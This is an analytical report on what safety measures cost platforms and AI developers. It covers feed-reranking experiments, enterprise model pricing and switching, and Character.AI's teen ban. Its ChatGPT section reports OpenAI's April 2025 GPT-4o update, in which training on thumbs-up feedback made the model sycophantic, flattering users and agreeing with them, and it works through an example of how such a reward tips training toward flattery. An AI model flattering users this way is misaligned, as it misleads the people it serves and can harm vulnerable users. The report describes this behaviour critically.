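A platform can also leave harmful posts in the feed and move them further down. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Their experiment lasted six months around the 2024 US presidential election and included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the normal feeds. It also relied on a browser extension, which sent the top 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order. The five rankings were:

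- Uprank Bridging, which moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced political posts with ones that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
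- Add News, which inserted articles from 95 credible news outlets of different political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

On average across the five, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. In the toxic-post experiment, a drop of 1.3 minutes a day was 9.2% of participants' time on Facebook in their browsers, so they spent about 14 minutes a day there. If people in this experiment spent about as long, their time on Facebook fell by around 2.6%.

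The increase on X is the more surprising result. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes make a feed better for society without making it worse for business. X's ranking may have been less well tuned than Facebook's. A safety change may therefore reduce the time users spend on a well-tuned feed but not on a poorly tuned one.

The rankings also made people slightly less hostile to the other political party. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown in two and a half years in the United States. But people reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts they didn't follow.

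The ranking that moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down reduced hostility by more than the average of the five, and people's reported experiences did not get significantly worse. It targeted much the same material as the extension that hid toxic posts. The two experiments had different participants and took place in different years, so the comparison is rough, but moving toxic posts down seems to cost a platform much less than removing them.

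Showing Facebook users less content from sources that shared their political views did not measurably reduce the time they spent on the platform, according to an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues.

### What these losses would cost Meta

The evidence suggests that targeted safety changes to the order of posts reduce engagement by a few percent at most. But hiding all toxic text, which removed 7% of what people saw across three platforms, reduced the time they spent on Facebook by 9.2%, evidently because toxic posts held more attention than the average post.

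If all of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion had fallen in proportion to time spent, it would have lost roughly $5 billion at a 2.6% fall and about $18 billion at 9.2%. With a 40% profit margin and unchanged costs, profit would have fallen by 6.5% or 23%. Meta could survive the larger loss, which is similar to the 8% of revenue it expected Apple's tracking prompt to cost it in 2022. A 27% loss of revenue, in proportion to the fall in ads seen, would remove about two thirds of its profit. Meta would still make money, but a company like Snap, which made no profit in 2022, would be in serious trouble.

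Meta could recover some of the lost revenue by showing more ads. Showing 2.7% more ads per minute would make up for a 2.6% drop in the time users spend. Users would probably tolerate this, since they reacted little when researchers hid most of Facebook's ads, but they might learn to ignore some of the ads, as Google's users did.

Meta might not accept such a loss. Even the 2.6% loss is 17 times Meta's 0.15% guardrail for fighting scam ads. That limit applied to one team for half a year, and managers may treat a redesign of the feed differently. Still, a proposal to rerank Facebook to reduce political hostility would have to compete with engineers' changes that had just raised time spent by 8%.

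### Do short tests overstate the cost?

If people come to prefer a safer feed, they may stay longer, and the loss will shrink or turn into a gain, as it did after YouTube demoted trashy videos. The six-month experiment gives less reason to expect this. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so they think their results reflect lasting effects. If they are right, the loss of time on Facebook and the gain on X are both lasting. The decline in reported experiences also counts against the idea that people were coming to like the new feeds.

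The toxic-post experiment lasted only six weeks, so it could have understated the effect on time spent. If half of that effect takes about a month to appear, as can happen with effects on the number of daily users, a little over 60% would have appeared by the end of the experiment.

A new version can look better or worse in a test just because it is new. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that when Netflix changed how existing members did something, such as searching for actors, the results were often negative because people had to learn the new way. When only the choice of titles changed, people discovered things they had overlooked, and the new version looked better than it was. Netflix therefore preferred to test on new members, usually for two to six months. If a social media company tests a safer ranking on long-standing users, the results may partly reflect their reaction to the change.

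A/B tests also leave out people who join because a friend recommends the service. Netflix compared countries with and without certain changes to the service, and concluded that word of mouth might bring in about as many new members as the changes retained. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call these estimates quite unreliable. If they are roughly right, an A/B test captures only about half of the effect on membership, whether a change makes the service better or worse.

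Short tests are therefore most likely to overstate the cost of removing content that people watch and then regret, and to understate the cost of making the feed less relevant.

Even a long test leaves out how a change affects what people post. Users who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. If a platform hid toxic posts for everyone, people would soon write fewer of them. That would improve safety, but it might reduce engagement further if toxic posts help keep people scrolling.

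Professional publishers respond to ranking too. In the autumn of 2018, after Facebook introduced its new metric, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that Peretti pointed to a BuzzFeed post about the faults of white people, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding readers. A ranking that stopped rewarding arguments would give publishers a reason to put more work into the articles on animals, and the platform would have better harmless posts to show in place of the harmful ones. A test on a small share of users can't measure this, because publishers write for the feed that everyone else still sees.

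## Language models sold to businesses

Businesses have mostly switched language models more slowly than prices and test scores would suggest, although part of the market became much less loyal in 2026. In theory, a developer whose model got three points worse should lose customers quickly, because a business, unlike someone scrolling through a slightly worse feed, can send the same thousand requests to two models and count the mistakes.

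### How businesses buy models

Most businesses connect their software to a model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. They pay one price for the tokens they send and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) lists the November 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-5 as $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million written. At those prices, sending a 10,000-token document and getting back a 1,000-token summary cost 2.25 cents.

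A business can buy access to a model from its developer, from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, or through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which adds a fee of about 5%. Activant Capital, an investment firm, argues that large companies mostly use the cloud companies and choose what to buy based on legal compliance, control over where data is kept, and cost. Marketplaces make it easy to switch models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes changing models on AI Gateway, Vercel's own marketplace, as a one-line edit.

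Switching models takes more than that edit. Instructions that suit one model may not suit another, so careful buyers first test the new model on their own tasks.

### The price of a benchmark point

The study by Demirer and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what one point of quality is worth. They collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and matched them with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which scores models out of 100 using eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They also obtained records of which models each firm used on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. Azure's customers are probably more established firms, but they had fewer models to choose from. Demirer and colleagues published a shorter version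 of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

Across 152 models on sale in December 2025, each additional index point was associated with a 3.9% higher price. The figure ranged from about 3% to 5%, depending on which other model features the researchers took into account. If a safety measure lowered a model's score by three points and the developer cut its price in line with this pattern, the price would fall by 8% to 14%. The votes on Arena implied a much smaller loss, about 1.8% of sales for a firm with half the market.

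The price pattern is a correlation and may overstate the loss. Better models are often larger and cost more to run, so part of their higher price covers that cost. Demirer and colleagues also warn that a point near the top of the index may be worth more or less than a point near the bottom.

Index scores alone explained 10% of the variation in log prices. When the researchers added whether a model was open-weight, whether it could reason before answering and how much text it could take in, the share rose to 42%. Adding the model's age and developer raised it to 59%.

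Most buyers also choose models well below the best available. In late 2025, the top model scored above 70, but 90% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored about 60 or less. The average score was 51 for programming, 47 for science and 32 for translation. Even programmers, the most demanding group, typically used models about 20 points below the top, so a three-point loss at the top would have made no difference to many of them.

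Demirer and colleagues estimated how buyers respond to price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens, so a host that cut its price earned roughly the same revenue as before. This is a weak response, given that the hosts sell technically the same product. Buyers' own response may be even weaker, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The estimate covers short-run changes between hosts, so we can't use it to predict how many customers would leave a closed model that got worse.

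### What the premium on closed models pays for

Nagle and Yue examined OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, yet closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue.

Many buyers paid more for a model with lower scores. Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67% and on a coding test by 52% to 46%. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue estimated that, after adjusting for price and test scores, open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones, although some versions of this estimate were not statistically significant.

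They then simulated moving every customer of such a closed model to an open-weight model that was both cheaper and better on the tests. Average prices fell by about 71%, and average scores rose by 14%. Scaled up to the whole market for 2025, the savings would have come to $24.8 billion. That total is very rough, because OpenRouter handled only around 1% of the market.

Several reasons could explain why buyers passed up these savings, and they have different implications for a developer considering a safety measure.

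Benchmarks can miss qualities that affect which model customers choose. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9%. Claude also cost $3 per million tokens sent, against $1.25 for Gemini. Yet Claude was the more popular of the two in both coding apps that Fradkin examined in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, or that the apps worked better with it.

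Small differences in reliability could also matter more to a buyer than they do on a test, because software agents call a model many times to finish one task. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents accounted for 19% of the tokens on its marketplace in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 60.5% of tasks, and one that gets 98.8% right finishes 54.7%, almost a tenth fewer. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

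If customers pay the premium for this kind of quality, a safety measure could cost a lot of revenue even when benchmark scores barely change. It could also cost little when scores fall, as long as the model still does well at what its customers value.

Trust may also matter to buyers. They may want a familiar supplier, technical support, or assurances about what happens to their data, and some avoid Chinese models. A developer that offers these things could probably keep its customers even if its model were slightly worse. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a commentary on the work of Demirer and colleagues, includes a developer's safety policy among the things that may affect a buyer's choice. A safety measure might therefore attract some customers and drive away others, though nobody has measured how many.

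Habit and the cost of testing could also keep buyers from switching models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that researchers at a workshop were surprised by how many users older models kept on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. They suggested that trying out a new model may be more expensive than it looks, or that firms had built their products around the old one. Habit keeps customers from leaving over a small loss of quality, but only until they have another reason to compare suppliers.

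OpenRouter's data could overstate or understate how much businesses use open-weight models. Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are unusually willing to try alternatives, so other businesses probably use open-weight models even less. Activant Capital points out that OpenRouter doesn't host models that companies have adapted with their own data, which is where open-weight models are strongest.

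### The growth of open-weight models in 2026

In the OpenRouter data, open-weight models' share of tokens briefly rose above 30%, reaching 45% in August 2025 before falling to 25% by December. On Vercel's gateway, their share rose much further in 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the figures for August, and Vercel's own report gives those for earlier months.

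| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In August, an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one, so closed models still received 86% of the money. The average price per token on the gateway fell 23.2% that month, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

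The gain in spending is better evidence about the premium than the gain in tokens. Through June, the growth in open-weight models came mainly from DeepSeek, whose models are very cheap, and it hardly affected spending. Then two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, released models that could handle long tasks for agents. These models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's, and they accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July. Businesses were evidently willing to pay more for a more capable open-weight model, which suggests that at least part of the premium on closed models had been for quality that earlier open-weight models lacked.

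Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model they need, much as in Hao and Merrill's theory of quality thresholds, and then choose on price among the models that qualify. Google's experience fits this description and shows that an easily replaced model can lose more than half its share in a month. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from 24% in June to 11% in July, and most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants.

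Anthropic, by contrast, sold few cheap tokens and received 65% of all spending on the gateway in July from 30% of the tokens. Its share of spending had been above 60% in every month that Vercel measured.

Vercel's customers probably switch models more than most, since easy switching is a reason to use a gateway. Three quarters of the teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. On Azure a year earlier, most firms that used several models relied on one for over 90% of their use.

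Use by larger companies has grown too. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in a live product. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples and called the trend a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work. Such a ban would partly protect American developers from cheaper rivals, so a small loss of quality would do them less harm.

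### What happens when a rival releases a better model

In the logit model, a firm loses the same share of the market whether its own model gets three points worse or its rival's gets three points better. Developers rarely make a model worse on purpose, but they release better ones every few weeks, so the effect of lower quality can be tested indirectly by measuring how much share a firm loses when a rival releases a better model.

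Fradkin studied three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply. Use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, with no clear drop for any rival. Demirer and colleagues found the same after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, in August 2025.

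Customers therefore seem much quicker to take an upgrade from their current supplier than to move to another one. This helps explain why Anthropic keeps most of the spending even though the leading model can change every few months. A developer may still be able to move its existing customers onto a new model that is slightly worse than it could have been.

The charts show numbers of tokens rather than market shares, which weakens the evidence. Total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, so a model with steady use was losing market share, and the new model may have taken customers who would otherwise have chosen the existing one. For example, after xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, use of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 continued on its earlier trend, but xAI gained a substantial share of the market from Anthropic and Google. The releases were also not experiments,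 and free access and usage limits could have affected how much developers used the new models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at first free, with a limit on each developer's use, and some coding apps offered Grok for free.

Most of what a developer loses by falling behind may thus be new business that goes elsewhere. This loss would not show up as a fall in revenue, and it could take months to become obvious.

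### Models that got worse or disappeared

No developer has published a version of Google's experiment for language models, making a model worse for some business customers and measuring the effect on revenue. The closest evidence comes from cases where a model got worse by accident.

In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three bugs in the systems that run Claude had made some of its answers worse during August and early September. Demirer and colleagues plotted the use of leading models over the 20 days before and after Grok's launch in late August, which covers the same weeks. Use of Claude Sonnet 4, one of the affected models, stayed on a steady trend. In the week of September 14, Anthropic still earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, more than three times as much as Google, according to Nagle and Yue.

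This suggests that a temporary loss of quality did little immediate damage to sales. But the bugs affected only a minority of requests, and a few weeks may be too short for a company to test and adopt an alternative. Programmers who got a bad answer may also have asked again, as Bing's users did, which would have increased the number of tokens.

In June 2026, an export-control suspension took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. When it returned on July 1, its daily use on Vercel's gateway recovered almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. The model soon accounted for 13.2% of the gateway's spending.

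The recovery shows that demand for a top model can survive a short absence. It is weaker evidence of loyalty, because so many of the users were new. Total use of the gateway was also growing quickly, so the same number of tokens was a smaller share of the market than before. Customers also may not notice a slight drop in a model's quality the way they notice losing access to it.

### Revenue and market share in late 2026

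Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's was about $50 billion in early October. Both figures include consumer subscriptions as well as sales to businesses.

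Part of the gap comes from different accounting methods. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be around $70 billion.

Both companies have grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Growth has since been less steady, and it slowed in the third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a surge in a single month and a warning in Anthropic's filing that growth may slow sharply.

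Estimates of each company's share of business spending differ widely, and some come from the companies' own investors. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic, put Anthropic first in its 2025 survey with 40% of spending, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI first in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, with about 56% of spending by the large companies it surveyed, although Anthropic and Google were gaining. The two firms may have asked different kinds of companies about different kinds of spending, but the gap between their results still shows how little anyone outside the labs knows about market share.

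The market is growing so quickly that figures for market share soon go out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times as much as in 2025. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026.

A company growing this fast can survive most losses of quality for now. Losing three points would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion to $11 billion a year, based on the two estimates of 1.8% and 14% of revenue. Its run rate rose by about 25% between the end of July and the end of October. At that pace, it would replace the lost revenue in between a week and two months, though it would still earn less than it would have without the safety measure.

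Anthropic has agreed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects $451.6 billion of this to fall due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, which is more than its current revenue. The company therefore needs to keep growing, and its managers have reason to worry about anything that might slow sales, even if losing a few percent of today's revenue would not threaten the business.

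### Frontier lag

A loss of quality can also be expressed as time. The frontier lag of a model is the number of months it is behind the best one available. To find the lag that a safety measure causes, divide the points it costs by the points the frontier gains each month:

lag in months = points lost / points the frontier gains per month

On the Artificial Analysis index, the best model of late 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 8. By December 2025, the best score was just above 70, a gain of about 62 points in 37 months, or 1.7 points a month. At that rate, a safety measure that lowered a leading model's score by three points would put it about 1.8 months behind, and one that lowered it by half a point would put it about nine days behind.

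If frontier models now improve twice as fast, the safety measure that lowers a model's score by three points puts it less than a month behind. The model still scores three points lower than it would have without the measure, but the developer can make up the loss sooner.

Progress on the index has also been uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year, while later models often led for a few months by a small margin. A developer that lost the same three points could stay in first place in one month and fall behind several rivals in another. Late November 2026 would have been a bad time for such a loss. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same capability score, 174, on a different scale from the index.

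Expressing the loss in months allows comparison with a delay. Holding a model back for eight weeks of safety testing leaves customers about as far behind as releasing it on time but three points worse. The delay ends when the model comes out, but the three-point loss continues if every later model has the same safety measure. If a measure slowed research and reduced a developer's monthly gains by 10%, the developer would fall another 1.2 months behind every year.

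A lag costs a developer more when customers move quickly to newer models. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of the tokens in July 2026 went to models added in the previous six months. A developer six months behind would have been competing mainly for the other 19%. A lag of 1.8 months is much less serious, particularly if the developer's customers wait for its next model instead of switching to a competitor's.

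A lag in quality matters more when cheap rivals are close behind. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. If a closed developer has a 13-week lead, a lag of 1.8 months would use up about 60% of the time before an open-weight model catches up. After that, prices can fall very fast. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or roughly 25% a month.

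## ChatGPT's withdrawn update and the market for consumer chatbots

Businesses can test a language model before they buy it, but people who use a chatbot in their own time mostly judge it by whether they like its answers, and flattering answers are easy to like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Six months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users.

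### A new reward signal

The update changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores using several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. Each signal has a weight, so changing the weights changes which answers score highest.

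For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

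An invented example shows how adding a thumbs signal can make training favour flattery. Someone asks whether to leave a steady job to open a café that sells soggy cereal. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Training then favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

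OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it does not blame the thumbs signal alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

### Why the A/B test favoured the worse model

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good evaluation and A/B results, and it decided to go by the results. It started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints and internal data to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier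 version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation of the decision. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

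OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed it informally, but the employees' account makes it harder to see the launch as an innocent oversight.

The A/B test favoured HH partly because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers users prefer, and by how much they use the model. A model trained to collect thumbs-ups will do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. Bing's metrics were similarly misleading when a bug raised searches and revenue, though the bug frustrated users, while HH pleased them.

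The test was also too short to show how people would feel about constant praise after a month. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering enough how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small number of people. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 100,000, that would be 70 people. An update could double that number without visibly changing the group's average rating.

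Training on user preferences had worked well for OpenAI before. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report on how the company built GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected in user votes on Arena. One person who worked on the model described the resulting rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing this kind of training could make the model unsafe.

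### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI's April rollback left some of the flattery in place. The company went back to GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that had become too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The company gave up the extra return visits that HH had brought but kept those gains in capability.

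In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The technology newsletter Platformer judged it clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing. But many people missed GPT-4o's warmth, and after a large backlash, Altman restored the older model for paying subscribers.

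That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from having too much influence again.

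Turley's message is the best evidence that OpenAI believed safety reduced engagement, but it doesn't show by how much. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in tone, speed and much else. A model can be cold without being safe, and some users may have disliked only GPT-5's coldness.

ChatGPT grew more slowly than OpenAI wanted after GPT-5 came out. It reached a record 910 million weekly users, short of the 1 billion OpenAI had hoped for by the end of 2025, according to Palazzolo and Drew in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales, and was struggling to keep subscribers. Neither report isolates the effect of the safer model.

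OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number could be several times higher, because the *Times* put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions. Some GPT-4o users complained that the newest model's guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

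OpenAI has not published how many of them left. If 500,000 people had each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, the company would have lost $120 million a year, or about 0.2% of its revenue run rate in October 2026. In the month of the retirement, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, The Decoder reported. With growth that fast, the total number of users would still have risen after a loss of half a million.

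Retiring GPT-4o in August 2025 would probably have cost OpenAI more than retiring it six months later. In the meantime, OpenAI made its newer models warmer and let people choose styles such as "Friendly", so fewer users had a reason to object when it retired GPT-4o.

### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters, chose to give up its chat users under 18. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for them by November 25 and limit those chats to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company was under pressure from regulators, and the family of a user who had killed himself after chatting with one of its chatbots had sued it.

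At the time, Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Use by teenagers had already fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards, such as limits on romantic dialogue (Dataconomy, 2025, describes several), so the ban accounts for only part of the teenage use lost to safety measures. The 10% may be too low, since some teenagers presumably claimed to be adults.

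Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive told the court under oath that it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app. Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the filing does not date these figures, so they could predate the ban.

If these figures are recent, the number of users fell by 8 million, or 40%, in about a year. Only around 2 million users were under 18, so the ban could directly explain about a quarter of the fall. Age checks may have put off some adults too. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also made its product worse to save money, which could have driven users away even without the ban.

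Character.AI's monthly ad revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025, before the ban, to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million that month, for a total of $5.3 million. If teenagers had still been using the service and had accounted for 10% of revenue, they would have added about $0.6 million a month. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so this would not have covered its losses.

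It might even have lost more money. Computing made up 45% of the company's costs. If that share applied in August 2026, computing cost about $6 million, more than the app's entire revenue. Losing a user who chatted and paid an average amount would then have reduced the company's loss.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.AI blamed its failure on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." Koebler reads the court filing as an admission that the business was unsustainable even without its large legal bills. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property. That deal would not keep the app running. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Character.AI's failure is poor evidence on whether a profitable chatbot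 company could afford an age limit.

### Market shares through October 2026

If safer models drove people away from ChatGPT, its market share might show it. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, counts visits to the websites of seven general-purpose chatbots. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives each one's share of the total:

| Chatbot | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
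|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 79.0% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Grok (xAI) | 1.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
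| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

These figures leave out phone apps and chatbots inside other products, so they understate use of Gemini and Copilot especially. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market in May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Surveys find a similar order, with Claude further behind. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that in February 2026, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude.

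ChatGPT's share was higher in May 2025 than in February, so withdrawing the flattering update did no visible damage. The share stayed at 78% to 79% through August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and then fell by about 24.5 points, or almost a third, in nine months. The timing alone does not show that the switch to the safer model caused the drop.

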